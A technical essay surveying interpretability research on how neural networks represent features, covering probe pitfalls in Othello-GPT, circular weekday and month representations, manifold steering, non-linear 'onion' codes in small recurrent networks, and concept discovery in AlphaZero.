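A control task would probably not have exposed the mistake in the Othello study, because it tests for memorisation, and the non-linear probe had instead combined two variables that the network did store, using a rule that held for every game. The comparison with a random network could not reveal the mistake either, since a random network has no "mine" feature for the probe to multiply. Both checks guard against a probe that succeeds without using features the network has learned, but a probe can also compute a concept from real features, and a more powerful probe can compute more such concepts.

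For the same reason, a probe's success at reading a concept does not show that the network uses it. The non-linear probe read "black" and "white" with 98.7% accuracy from a network that, as far as anyone can tell, uses "mine" and "yours" instead. Lee and colleagues therefore test separately whether the network uses a concept.

The vector a probe finds may also be the wrong one to intervene with. Garg and colleagues show that the direction that reads a feature and the direction that represents it can be almost at right angles. For example, suppose the vector for "cat" is $(1, 0)$ and the vector for "happy" is $(1, 1)$. The probe for "cat" must give zero for "happy", so it is $(1, -1)$, and by the same reasoning the probe for "happy" is $(0, 1)$. Both probes read their features perfectly, but adding the cat probe's vector to an activation raises the "cat" reading by 2 and lowers the "happy"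 reading by 1. A researcher who used it for steering would get a side effect and might attribute it to the representation. Garg and colleagues also show that the two directions must be closer to each other if both vectors are limited in length.

Part of a network can remain unexplained even when probes read it accurately and edits succeed. From about the middle of the game on, Othello-GPT often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the complete board, so it cannot have derived those moves from a finished board. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 mistakes per case against 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, perhaps including shortcuts for a nearly full board.

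A direction found on one kind of data may not work on another. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides an unusually clean test of this. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, and a word's first letter usually indicates its sound, so a probe trained on ordinary words might learn only about first letters. Kim and Lee trained a linear probe on the vectors that three small language models assign to words such as "apple" and "banana", where spelling and sound agree, and tested it only on words such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter gives the wrong answer. The probe was right on 41 of 41 words in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

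They also checked whether one direction held all the information the probes could use. After they removed it from the word vectors, neither a new linear probe nor a non-linear one did better than chance in cross-validation. To test whether the models use this direction, they made up 500 artificial words for each model and varied only the amount of the direction in each. As the amount increased, the models switched from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these words, so they could not have relied on memory of them. The direction had no comparable effect when Kim and Lee asked the models outright about the words' sounds, which suggests that it drives the choice of article but is not what the models use to answer questions about sound.

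This is close to the best evidence available for a single linear feature, but it concerns an easy setting. A model's word vectors are the same wherever the word appears, so they cannot change over the course of a text. Activations in later layers depend on everything that came before, and the evidence there is less consistent. Valer and colleagues (2026), whose work Rohweder and colleagues summarise, found that how linear a relation looks varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

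## Days of the week on a circle: features that need more than one dimension

A word either begins with a vowel sound or it doesn't, so a single direction can represent the difference. The days of the week are harder to fit on a line. If a network placed Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, they would be farther apart than any other pair of days, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. On a circle, every day can sit next to both of its neighbours.

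Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in several language models and gave evidence that two of the models use them for calendar arithmetic. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, challenges the claim that every feature lies along a line but keeps the claim that an activation is a sum of a few features.

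### When a plane holds one feature and when it holds two

Two numbers do not make a two-dimensional feature just because they occur together. Place names have a latitude and a longitude, for example, but a network could treat these as two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a rule for when a set of numbers belongs together. They define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that gives $d$ numbers for each input on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits those numbers into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions:

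- Separable: the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- Mixture: on some share of the inputs $b$ is always zero, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds are like this if each breed has its own axis, because a text about a poodle has nothing on the greyhound axis.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is *irreducible*. Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no answer, so the paper replaces each condition with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

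$$S(f) = \min I(a; b).$$

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one part by knowing the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. On a circle, each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions, and this holds for any rotation of the axes, so the index stays high. For points in a plane, Engels and colleagues estimate the index by trying 1,000 angles and counting the points in each cell of a 40 × 40 grid at each angle.

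The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v, c} P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

Here $v$ and $c$ determine the angle and position of the band, and $\varepsilon$, which the paper sets to 0.1, determines its width. Suppose seven dog breeds are equally common and each has its own axis. Six-sevenths of the points, or 86%, then have a value of zero on the poodle axis. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie on a circle, the best band passes through two of them and contains 29% of the points.

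The circle's score is much lower, at 29%, but still above zero. Under the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle are still a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains a fixed share of the inputs. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree for weekdays. The case for a single feature would be stronger if the model also used the positions between the days.

### A search that does not begin with a concept

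Engels and colleagues found the circles by searching through the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that an SAE, which is penalised for using many latents at once, would cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. So they grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and viewed the result in two dimensions chosen using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most.

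In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 sparse autoencoder latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three of them showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters at layer 8 and found days and months again. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

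The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone, with wider circles at stronger activations.

The scores rank these clusters high but do not single them out. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by combining the two indices, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the indices in another way moved months down to 105th.

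### Testing whether the models use the circles

A circle in a plot might play no part in what the model does. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", with every combination of starting point and interval up to a full cycle. The models gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
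| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama can do much of it, but both fail when the same problems are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

For these two models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all prompts. After this edit, only the circular part of that activation could indicate which day the question was about. In the early layers, the edit shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

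They also moved the point in Mistral to positions that never occur naturally, using a grid of 100 angles and a range of distances from the circle's centre. The distances ran from 0 to 2, with real days at 1. The day to which Mistral gave the highest probability depended on the angle.

Unlike the probe, the plane from the SAE search did not need labels for the days. Engels and colleagues repeated the edit in that plane and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the plane gave −2.01 and an ordinary circular probe gave −2.58. When they applied both at layer 6 without refitting, the plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03. The plane therefore carried over better between layers than the supervised probe did.

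Chris Olah had suggested a further test in Anthropic's July 2024 update. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, he wrote, that would favour a continuous feature over a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues report a similar result for Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifts towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This result comes from a plot of layer 30, not an intervention, so it shows that the model represents positions between days but not that it calculates with them.

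### What a circle refutes

The weekday circle counts against the claim that each feature is one direction, which is the claim behind Lee and colleagues' list of counterexamples. In the comments under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith defines a feature just as narrowly, as a direction with a specific function in the model. The circle does not count against Olah's broader sense of "linear", which requires only that features add and that a longer vector means more of the same thing. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote added after discussion of an earlier version. They call their features linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

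The grid experiment supports Olah's reading, because the model's preferred day still followed the angle when the length of the vector changed. But it does not show that the plane holds a single feature. The grid would look the same if the model had seven separate features, one for each day, with directions about 51 degrees apart in the plane, and picked the day whose direction gave the largest projection. The model would then prefer each day within a wedge around that day's direction, at any distance from the centre.

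The circle shows another reason why a reasonable probe can fail. If a researcher numbered the days from 1 to 7 and trained a linear regression to predict the number from a day's position on a perfect circle, the regression would explain only 66% of the variance, because the numbers jump from 7 back to 1 while the circle has no jump. Linear probes for the cosine and sine of the angle would be exact. The label has to match the form in which the network stores the variable, as with Othello's "mine" and "yours".

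### Circles from compression

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea that a circle can consist of separate one-dimensional features. They turned each Wikipedia passage into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which common words it contains. They trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. Each word is a feature in this setting, so the researchers know all the features in advance.

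The months still formed a circle, because of which words appear together. January occurs more often with December and February than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how many months separate them, the correlation matrix has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a matrix are waves around the year. The slowest wave comes as a matching pair, a cosine and a sine, so plotting month $k$ on that pair puts it at

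$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right).$$

PCA gave a circle on both the raw data and the directions the network had learned. A linear decoder recovered the individual months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. So the network had twelve readable features whose directions happened to form a circle.

This arrangement lets the network use fewer dimensions. Overlap between directions can help when words tend to occur together, whereas in the usual account of superposition it causes errors that the network must filter out. For example, when "December" is present, it adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is often present too. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It matters most when the network has few dimensions. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, placed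 them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each its own axis when it had twelve.

Prieto and colleagues do not think that compression explains every circle. They call a feature *presence-coding* if it marks whether something is there, such as the word "December", and *value-coding* if it stores a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate. A network that needs a quantity for a calculation may produce a circle or a map even when nothing in its data is correlated. They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, and another to say in which compass direction one US city lies from another. They found the sine and cosine values in the first network and the city coordinates in the second, and then tested how much each network depended on them:

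| Test accuracy | City directions | Modular addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. The months in Wikipedia pass this check, so compression could explain the circles in language models. GPT-2 has circles that it cannot use for arithmetic, which supports that explanation. In Mistral and Llama, the interventions show that the arithmetic uses the circle. Compression may have produced the circle in these models too, and training may then have built a calculation that uses it. Prieto and colleagues tested only small networks, so their results show that compression can create such circles but not that it did so in Mistral.

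*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports still finding a circle of months after deleting every co-occurrence between months from the word statistics. The circle can survive because other words also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" does the reverse. The time of year affects so many words that it leaves a strong pattern in the statistics as a whole. The twelve months seem to share a circle because they all depend on this same variable, which brings the compression account closer to the idea of one underlying quantity.

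Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalise the argument in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They prove that if the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group of symmetries, that group determines the functions from which the word vectors are built. A twelve-step cycle gives the circle of months, and the symmetry of a sphere gives the spherical arrangement that researchers have found for stars and other objects in the sky.

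The distinction between presence and value also separates the two readings of the linear hypothesis:

| Case | One direction per feature | Addition and scaling (Olah) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve month features, packed into a circle | Holds | Holds |
| Day of the week as a single circular feature | Fails | Holds |
| A city's longitude, stored as a coordinate | Holds | Fails |

Longitude lies along one direction, but doubling it gives a different place, not a stronger version of the same place. Prieto and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, features that encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle, may be an exception to Olah's rule. The problem is smaller for a complete circle, because doubling both the cosine and the sine leaves the angle unchanged. Neither reading is therefore a weaker version of the other, and a result can count against one while supporting the other.

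### Moving along the curve

If activations for weekdays lie on a curve, adding a steering vector may push them off it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. Thursday is three steps away, at 154 degrees, which is $(-0.90, 0.43)$. Steering halfway from Monday to Thursday in a straight line leads to $(0.05, 0.22)$, which is 0.22 from the centre. All the days are at distance 1, so no natural activation lies near this point.

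The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday has an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that used only the angle would still pass through the right days, but quickly. The nearest day by angle is Monday for the first 36% of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14% each, and Thursday for the last 36%. At a steady speed around the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would get 33% each. The signal is also much weaker near the middle of the line. In Olah's terms, the line fades one day out while bringing another in.

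Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) They used questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with that answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them in their known order.

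For linear steering, they replaced the model's activation with a point on the straight line between two averages,

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1 - t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. For *manifold steering*, they moved steadily between the two positions $u_0$ and $u_1$ measured along the curve, and used the function $s$ to turn each position back into an activation:

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1 - t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

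The test used 50 points along each path on 16 prompts. Along the curve, the model's probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the probabilities the model gives when nobody intervenes, then added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The table gives these totals (lower is better) and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of natural outputs (higher is better).

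| Task | Departure, curve | Departure, straight line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than steering along a straight line did. Part of this advantage is built into the method, because the curve is fitted to pass through or close to the average activation for each intermediate answer, and the straight line is drawn without those averages. On the way from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the researchers insert activations very similar to typical ones for Tuesday and Wednesday.

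A second experiment is less open to this objection because it worked in reverse. The researchers chose a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without constraining the search to the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was much weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

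Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that many failures of ordinary steering come from treating a curved space as flat. They have tested this only on concepts whose structure is known and appears directly in the model's answers. They name refusal and sycophancy as cases still to be tested, and nobody knows in advance how the values of sycophancy should be ordered.

### Looking for a curve without a name

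These experiments worked because people already know that Sunday comes before Monday. Part of the search for circles did not depend on that knowledge, because the separability and mixture indices use only the positions of points. They would give a curved feature the same score whether or not anyone could describe it. In GPT-2, 25 clusters other than weekdays and years ranked above the months, and some of these may be curved features that people do not recognise. Engels and colleagues say they do not know whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters or whether few such features exist.

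The search could also miss a curve that has no name. Engels and colleagues applied the indices only to two-dimensional views, so a feature that needs five dimensions might look like noise in each of them. Interference from other variables can hide even a simple circle. In Mistral, the answer to a weekday question also lies on a circle, but PCA did not reveal it until the team had subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day and the interval. They could do that only because they knew what those variables were.

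Grouping latents by direction is another weak point. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that similarity between directions is not always enough to find a curve. They group latents by whether the latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and say that this recovers known curves and finds new ones without labels. This makes a search more likely to find a shape nobody was looking for.

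Finding a shape does not show that the model uses it, and the existing tests of use relied much more on human knowledge than the search for shapes did. The calendar prompts had known answers, the circular probe needed the order of the days, and manifold steering needed that order to fit its curve. Wurgaft and colleagues list unsupervised curve fitting as future work. Without known answers or a known order, a high-scoring cluster could be an uninterpretable feature or a pattern in the data that the model ignores.

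A researcher could adapt the grid experiment to avoid some of this by taking a plane from an unexplained cluster, moving activations around it on texts where the cluster is active, and recording how the model's predictions change. If the predictions changed smoothly with the angle and kept the same pattern at different distances from the centre, that would be evidence that the model uses a circular feature, even if no one could say what it meant. Engels and colleagues report the grid experiment only for weekdays.

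## A recurrent network that stores order by magnitude: a non-linear counterexample

The weekday circle lies in a plane that linear methods can find. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a code with no such plane. They trained small networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and the smallest ones encoded each symbol's position by magnitude instead of direction. Linear methods could not read or change the symbol at a given position, but a simple non-linear rule could do both.

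### The task

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, its state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which every number in the state has a gate between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the state becomes

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $z_t$ holds the gates, $u_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. A gate at 1 overwrites the old number, and a gate at 0 keeps it.

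Each sequence had up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30. After a marker, the network had to repeat the sequence, and it received each symbol it produced as its next input. When the repetition starts, the network can hold the sequence only in its state. To repeat new sequences correctly, it must therefore store there which symbol was in each position.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million sequences. The smallest network repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more numbers repeated nearly all.

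### Two linear hypotheses

They first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Such a mapping is called an *alignment map*, a function that pairs parts of a network's activations with the variables of a proposed algorithm.

They then swapped coordinates between two runs of the trained network. Suppose it read XDYC in one run and BFAG in the other. Copying the coordinates for the first and third positions from the second run into the first should make it output BDAC. The edit counted as a success only if the whole output was correct.

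The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. A stored pair "D, then Y" is useful to a network that sees its own last output, because after producing D it can look up what comes next. (Sequences that contain the same symbol twice need something more.)

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last row is for a third hypothesis, which came later.

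| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear edit, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-linear "onion" edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The linear hypotheses explain the larger networks well. In the two smallest, both fail almost completely, although those networks can do the task.

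### Order as size

The gates' behavior suggested another explanation. In the network with 1,024 numbers, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, so each symbol went into its own part of the state. In the network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, and each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues called this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off the symbols stored at larger scales to reach those stored at smaller ones.

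The following illustration uses invented numbers, not values from a trained network. Let A be $(1, 0)$ and B be $(0, 1)$, and let the three positions have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state for ABA is then

$$1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.1 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.01 \cdot (1, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.10).$$

There are eight possible sequences:

| Sequence | State | Third symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | (1.11, 0.00) | A |
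| AAB | (1.10, 0.01) | B |
| ABA | (1.01, 0.10) | A |
| ABB | (1.00, 0.11) | B |
| BAA | (0.11, 1.00) | A |
| BAB | (0.10, 1.01) | B |
| BBA | (0.01, 1.10) | A |
| BBB | (0.00, 1.11) | B |

In every state the two numbers add up to 1.11, so all eight points lie on one straight line, in the order of the table. A linear probe can cut this line only once. That is enough for the first symbol, which is A in the first four rows and B in the rest. But the third symbol alternates between A and B from row to row, so the best linear probe gets five of the eight right.

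The digits of the second number also encode the sequence, with 0 for A and 1 for B, so BAB gives 1.01. Finding the third symbol therefore requires reading the last digit, which no threshold can do.

Peeling decodes all eight. In the state $(1.01, 0.10)$, for example, the first number is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting A at weight 1 leaves $(0.01, 0.10)$, where the second number is larger, so the next symbol is B. Subtracting B at weight 0.1 leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so the last symbol is A. This works because each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights. Csordás and colleagues built a similar toy model in which each weight was 0.4 times the one before, and it learned the task perfectly in all five training runs. Feedback makes peeling possible in the GRU, because the network receives the symbol it has just produced and can remove it from the state.

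Adding $(-0.01, 0.01)$ changes the third symbol from A to B whatever the first two are, so a fixed vector can edit a variable that no linear probe can read. Multiplying the vector by 10 makes it change the second symbol instead, and multiplying it by 100 makes it change the first. Vectors still combine by addition here, but scaling one changes what it means, which violates the second half of Olah's definition of "linear".

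### Testing the onion

To edit the real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$. To replace a symbol, they added the scaled difference between the new vector and the old one:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

The main term is $g\gamma^j$, which shrinks exponentially with position. In the network with 64 numbers, the edit succeeded 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, which removed the exponential decay. By a rough count, the formula has 2,200 adjustable values for this network and the linear alignment map has 2,700, so the formula did not do better because it had more adjustable values.

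The edit requires knowing which symbol is there now, but a probe built on the same idea does not. It picks the strongest symbol, subtracts that symbol's scaled vector and repeats. On the 64-number network, this probe was 97% accurate, compared with 1% for a linear probe and 4% for a general non-linear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once. The general probe failed to read a variable that the network certainly used, whereas in Othello-GPT a non-linear probe read a variable that the network apparently did not use.

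To check whether linear methods fail on states this small, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same sizes that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence. With 64 numbers, the network still solved the task, but the linear edit of pairs now succeeded 95% of the time and a linear probe was 89% accurate. The onion edit's success rate fell to 41%. So a state of 64 numbers can hold a linear code that linear methods can find, and the onion edit does not succeed on every network.

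The control also qualifies the paper's explanation of why onions form. A linear code needs a separate direction for each symbol in each position, or $30 \times 9 = 270$ directions (the paper says 300). An onion needs only 30, each used at different magnitudes. That saving matters in a small network, but the network without feedback did the task without it, so small size alone does not produce an onion.

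### Why this failure counts against the strong hypothesis

A linear search can fail because the network doesn't have the variable, but this network must have it, because the state is its only memory. The feature may instead be linear but meaningless to people, though "the third symbol" is a plain variable. The method may also be poor, but it worked on other networks of the same size. The remaining possibility is that the researchers tested the wrong variable, as happened with the first Othello result. Csordás and colleagues tried one alternative, pairs of symbols instead of single symbols, and the linear search then succeeded only in the larger networks.

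A defender of the strong LRH could relabel the features again and say that, in the illustration, "the sequence read as a decimal number" lies along a direction. This label omits the non-linear step of extracting each digit from the number, which the network needs in order to output separate symbols. If such labels were allowed, every code would be linear, because any state is a linear function of itself.

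This case is also stronger than a failed search because the onion formula specifies the code, and edits based on the formula work. It is the kind of counterexample Smith asked for under his post. One such network refutes the claim that all features in all networks are directions. Within the smallest networks, it also refutes the claim that "the vast majority" of features are directions, because those networks' states hold little besides the sequence.

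The linear representation hypothesis still has a narrower defence. In the illustration, A points the same way in every position. In the fitted formula, however, $s_j$ is a vector, and each number in the state can shrink at its own rate, so A in the first position and A in the second are not exactly parallel. One could then say that the network gives each of the 270 combinations its own vector and adds them up, which would satisfy Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation without linear accessibility. I would not put much weight on this defence, because the formula separates positions mainly by size, but it does mean that the experiment is stronger evidence against claims about what linear tools can find than against the claim that activations are sums.

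### How far the result reaches

Csordás and colleagues found that only the onion account worked in networks with 48 and 64 numbers. The switch to a linear code in larger networks is gradual. They count the 128-number network among the linear ones, yet its best linear edit succeeded only 54% of the time, against 89% for the onion edit. The onion edit also works in the largest networks, though linear edits work as well or better. They suggest that gates closing one after another look enough like a shrinking scale for the formula to imitate them. A successful onion edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code unless linear edits fail.

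The code also suits an unusual task, since it gives access to symbols in order or in reverse order but not at an arbitrary position. Its capacity depends on numerical precision, though 16-bit numbers were precise enough here. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models might still use something similar, because they have to fit a very large number of features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test this. Transformers can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so they have less need to store a whole sequence in one vector.

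### The search in pretrained language models

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. (Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper.) Since then, reviews have listed more counterexamples to the LRH. Barez and colleagues cite the onion alongside work by Engels, Tiblias, Feucht and Wurgaft. Lee and colleagues list spirals as well as circles. None of the candidates examined here is comparable to the onion, mostly because linear methods can still capture a curve inside a flat subspace.

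The most thorough causal study of them is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). It found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114.

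All of this took place in linear subspaces, so it is not an example of a non-linear code. Feucht and colleagues located the starting month and the interval in eight-dimensional subspaces and could swap them with over 95% accuracy just before the layer 18 step that adds them. The sum lies on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each of these periods divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same place on every circle, which may explain the odd answer. The model's weekday and month circles appear at the word for the day or month, but at the end of the question, where the addition happens, a circle for the answer could not be found reliably until layers 22 to 25. The calendar circle in this model can therefore hold the input without being used for the calculation.

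Wurgaft and colleagues also test manifold steering causally, but both of their routes from Monday to Thursday end at the same activation. Straight-line steering reaches the new day and goes wrong only on the way, whereas linear edits of the small GRUs fail at the destination. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with predictions that follow a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predictions too spread out when the mean reached 500, while following the curve of natural activations preserved their spread.

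Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements of colours, temperatures and dates in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving between points on them changed the model's output smoothly. In their mathematical model, each curve lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace and the curves combine by addition, so each is a multi-dimensional linear feature in Olah's sense, although they present these shapes as outside the LRH. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias and colleagues, 2025) scores how well lines, semicircles, circles and clusters fit a feature. Such a score can identify a shape but does not test whether the model uses it.

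Of the candidates, only the one in Kim's *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) is claimed to be more than a curve. Kim reports that editing two pretrained chat models through a non-linear map changed a behaviour that a linear map trained in the same way barely affected. But ordinary steering vectors, applied in many more places, changed that behaviour about as much, so linear methods can reach this feature too. The map is also a flexible neural network, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn in *Parasite Features* (2026) that arbitrary non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. Kim answers that the edit worked mainly in the middle layers, which suggests that the map cannot fit just anything. The evidence for the onion is stronger, because its formula was specific enough to fail on networks that stored the same sequences in another way.

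## AlphaZero: concepts people did not know, and knowledge with no separate representation

The small recurrent networks use a non-linear code, but people can describe what it stores. The opposite case, a direction whose meaning nobody knows, is harder to find because researchers usually search for a feature by its meaning. With a chess program, they can instead find a direction by using the program's preference for one line of play over another, even if no one can explain that preference.

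AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have.

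### From a preference to a vector

From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and weaker lines that it explored and rejected. Running the network on the positions along these lines gives one series of activations for the preferred line, $z_t^+$, and another for a rejected line, $z_t^-$, where $t$ counts the moves. Schut and colleagues look for a vector $v$ whose projection is larger on the preferred line at every step:

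$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only the best in its neighbourhood. (As written, $v = 0$ meets every condition, so a working version needs the difference to exceed some margin.)

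Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the preferred line's activations differ from the rejected line's by $(1, 0.5)$ after the first move and $(2, -1)$ after the second. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is $v = (1, 0)$, which gives differences of 1 and 2. The vector $(0, 1)$ fails because it gives a difference of $-1$ after the second move.

Schut and colleagues added conditions from rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To focus on knowledge AlphaZero acquired late, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

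This procedure uses no human labels, but finding a vector this way is very weak evidence that the vector stands for anything. Each layer they searched has 16,384 numbers. As with Cover's count of separable labellings, some vector in so large a space will separate almost any two lines of play, whether or not there was a single reason for choosing one over the other. Better evidence has to come from the steps that follow.

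### Filtering for teachable and new

If a vector captures a real concept, learning the right move in some positions that share the concept should help in other positions that share it. Schut and colleagues tested this by training a student network. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

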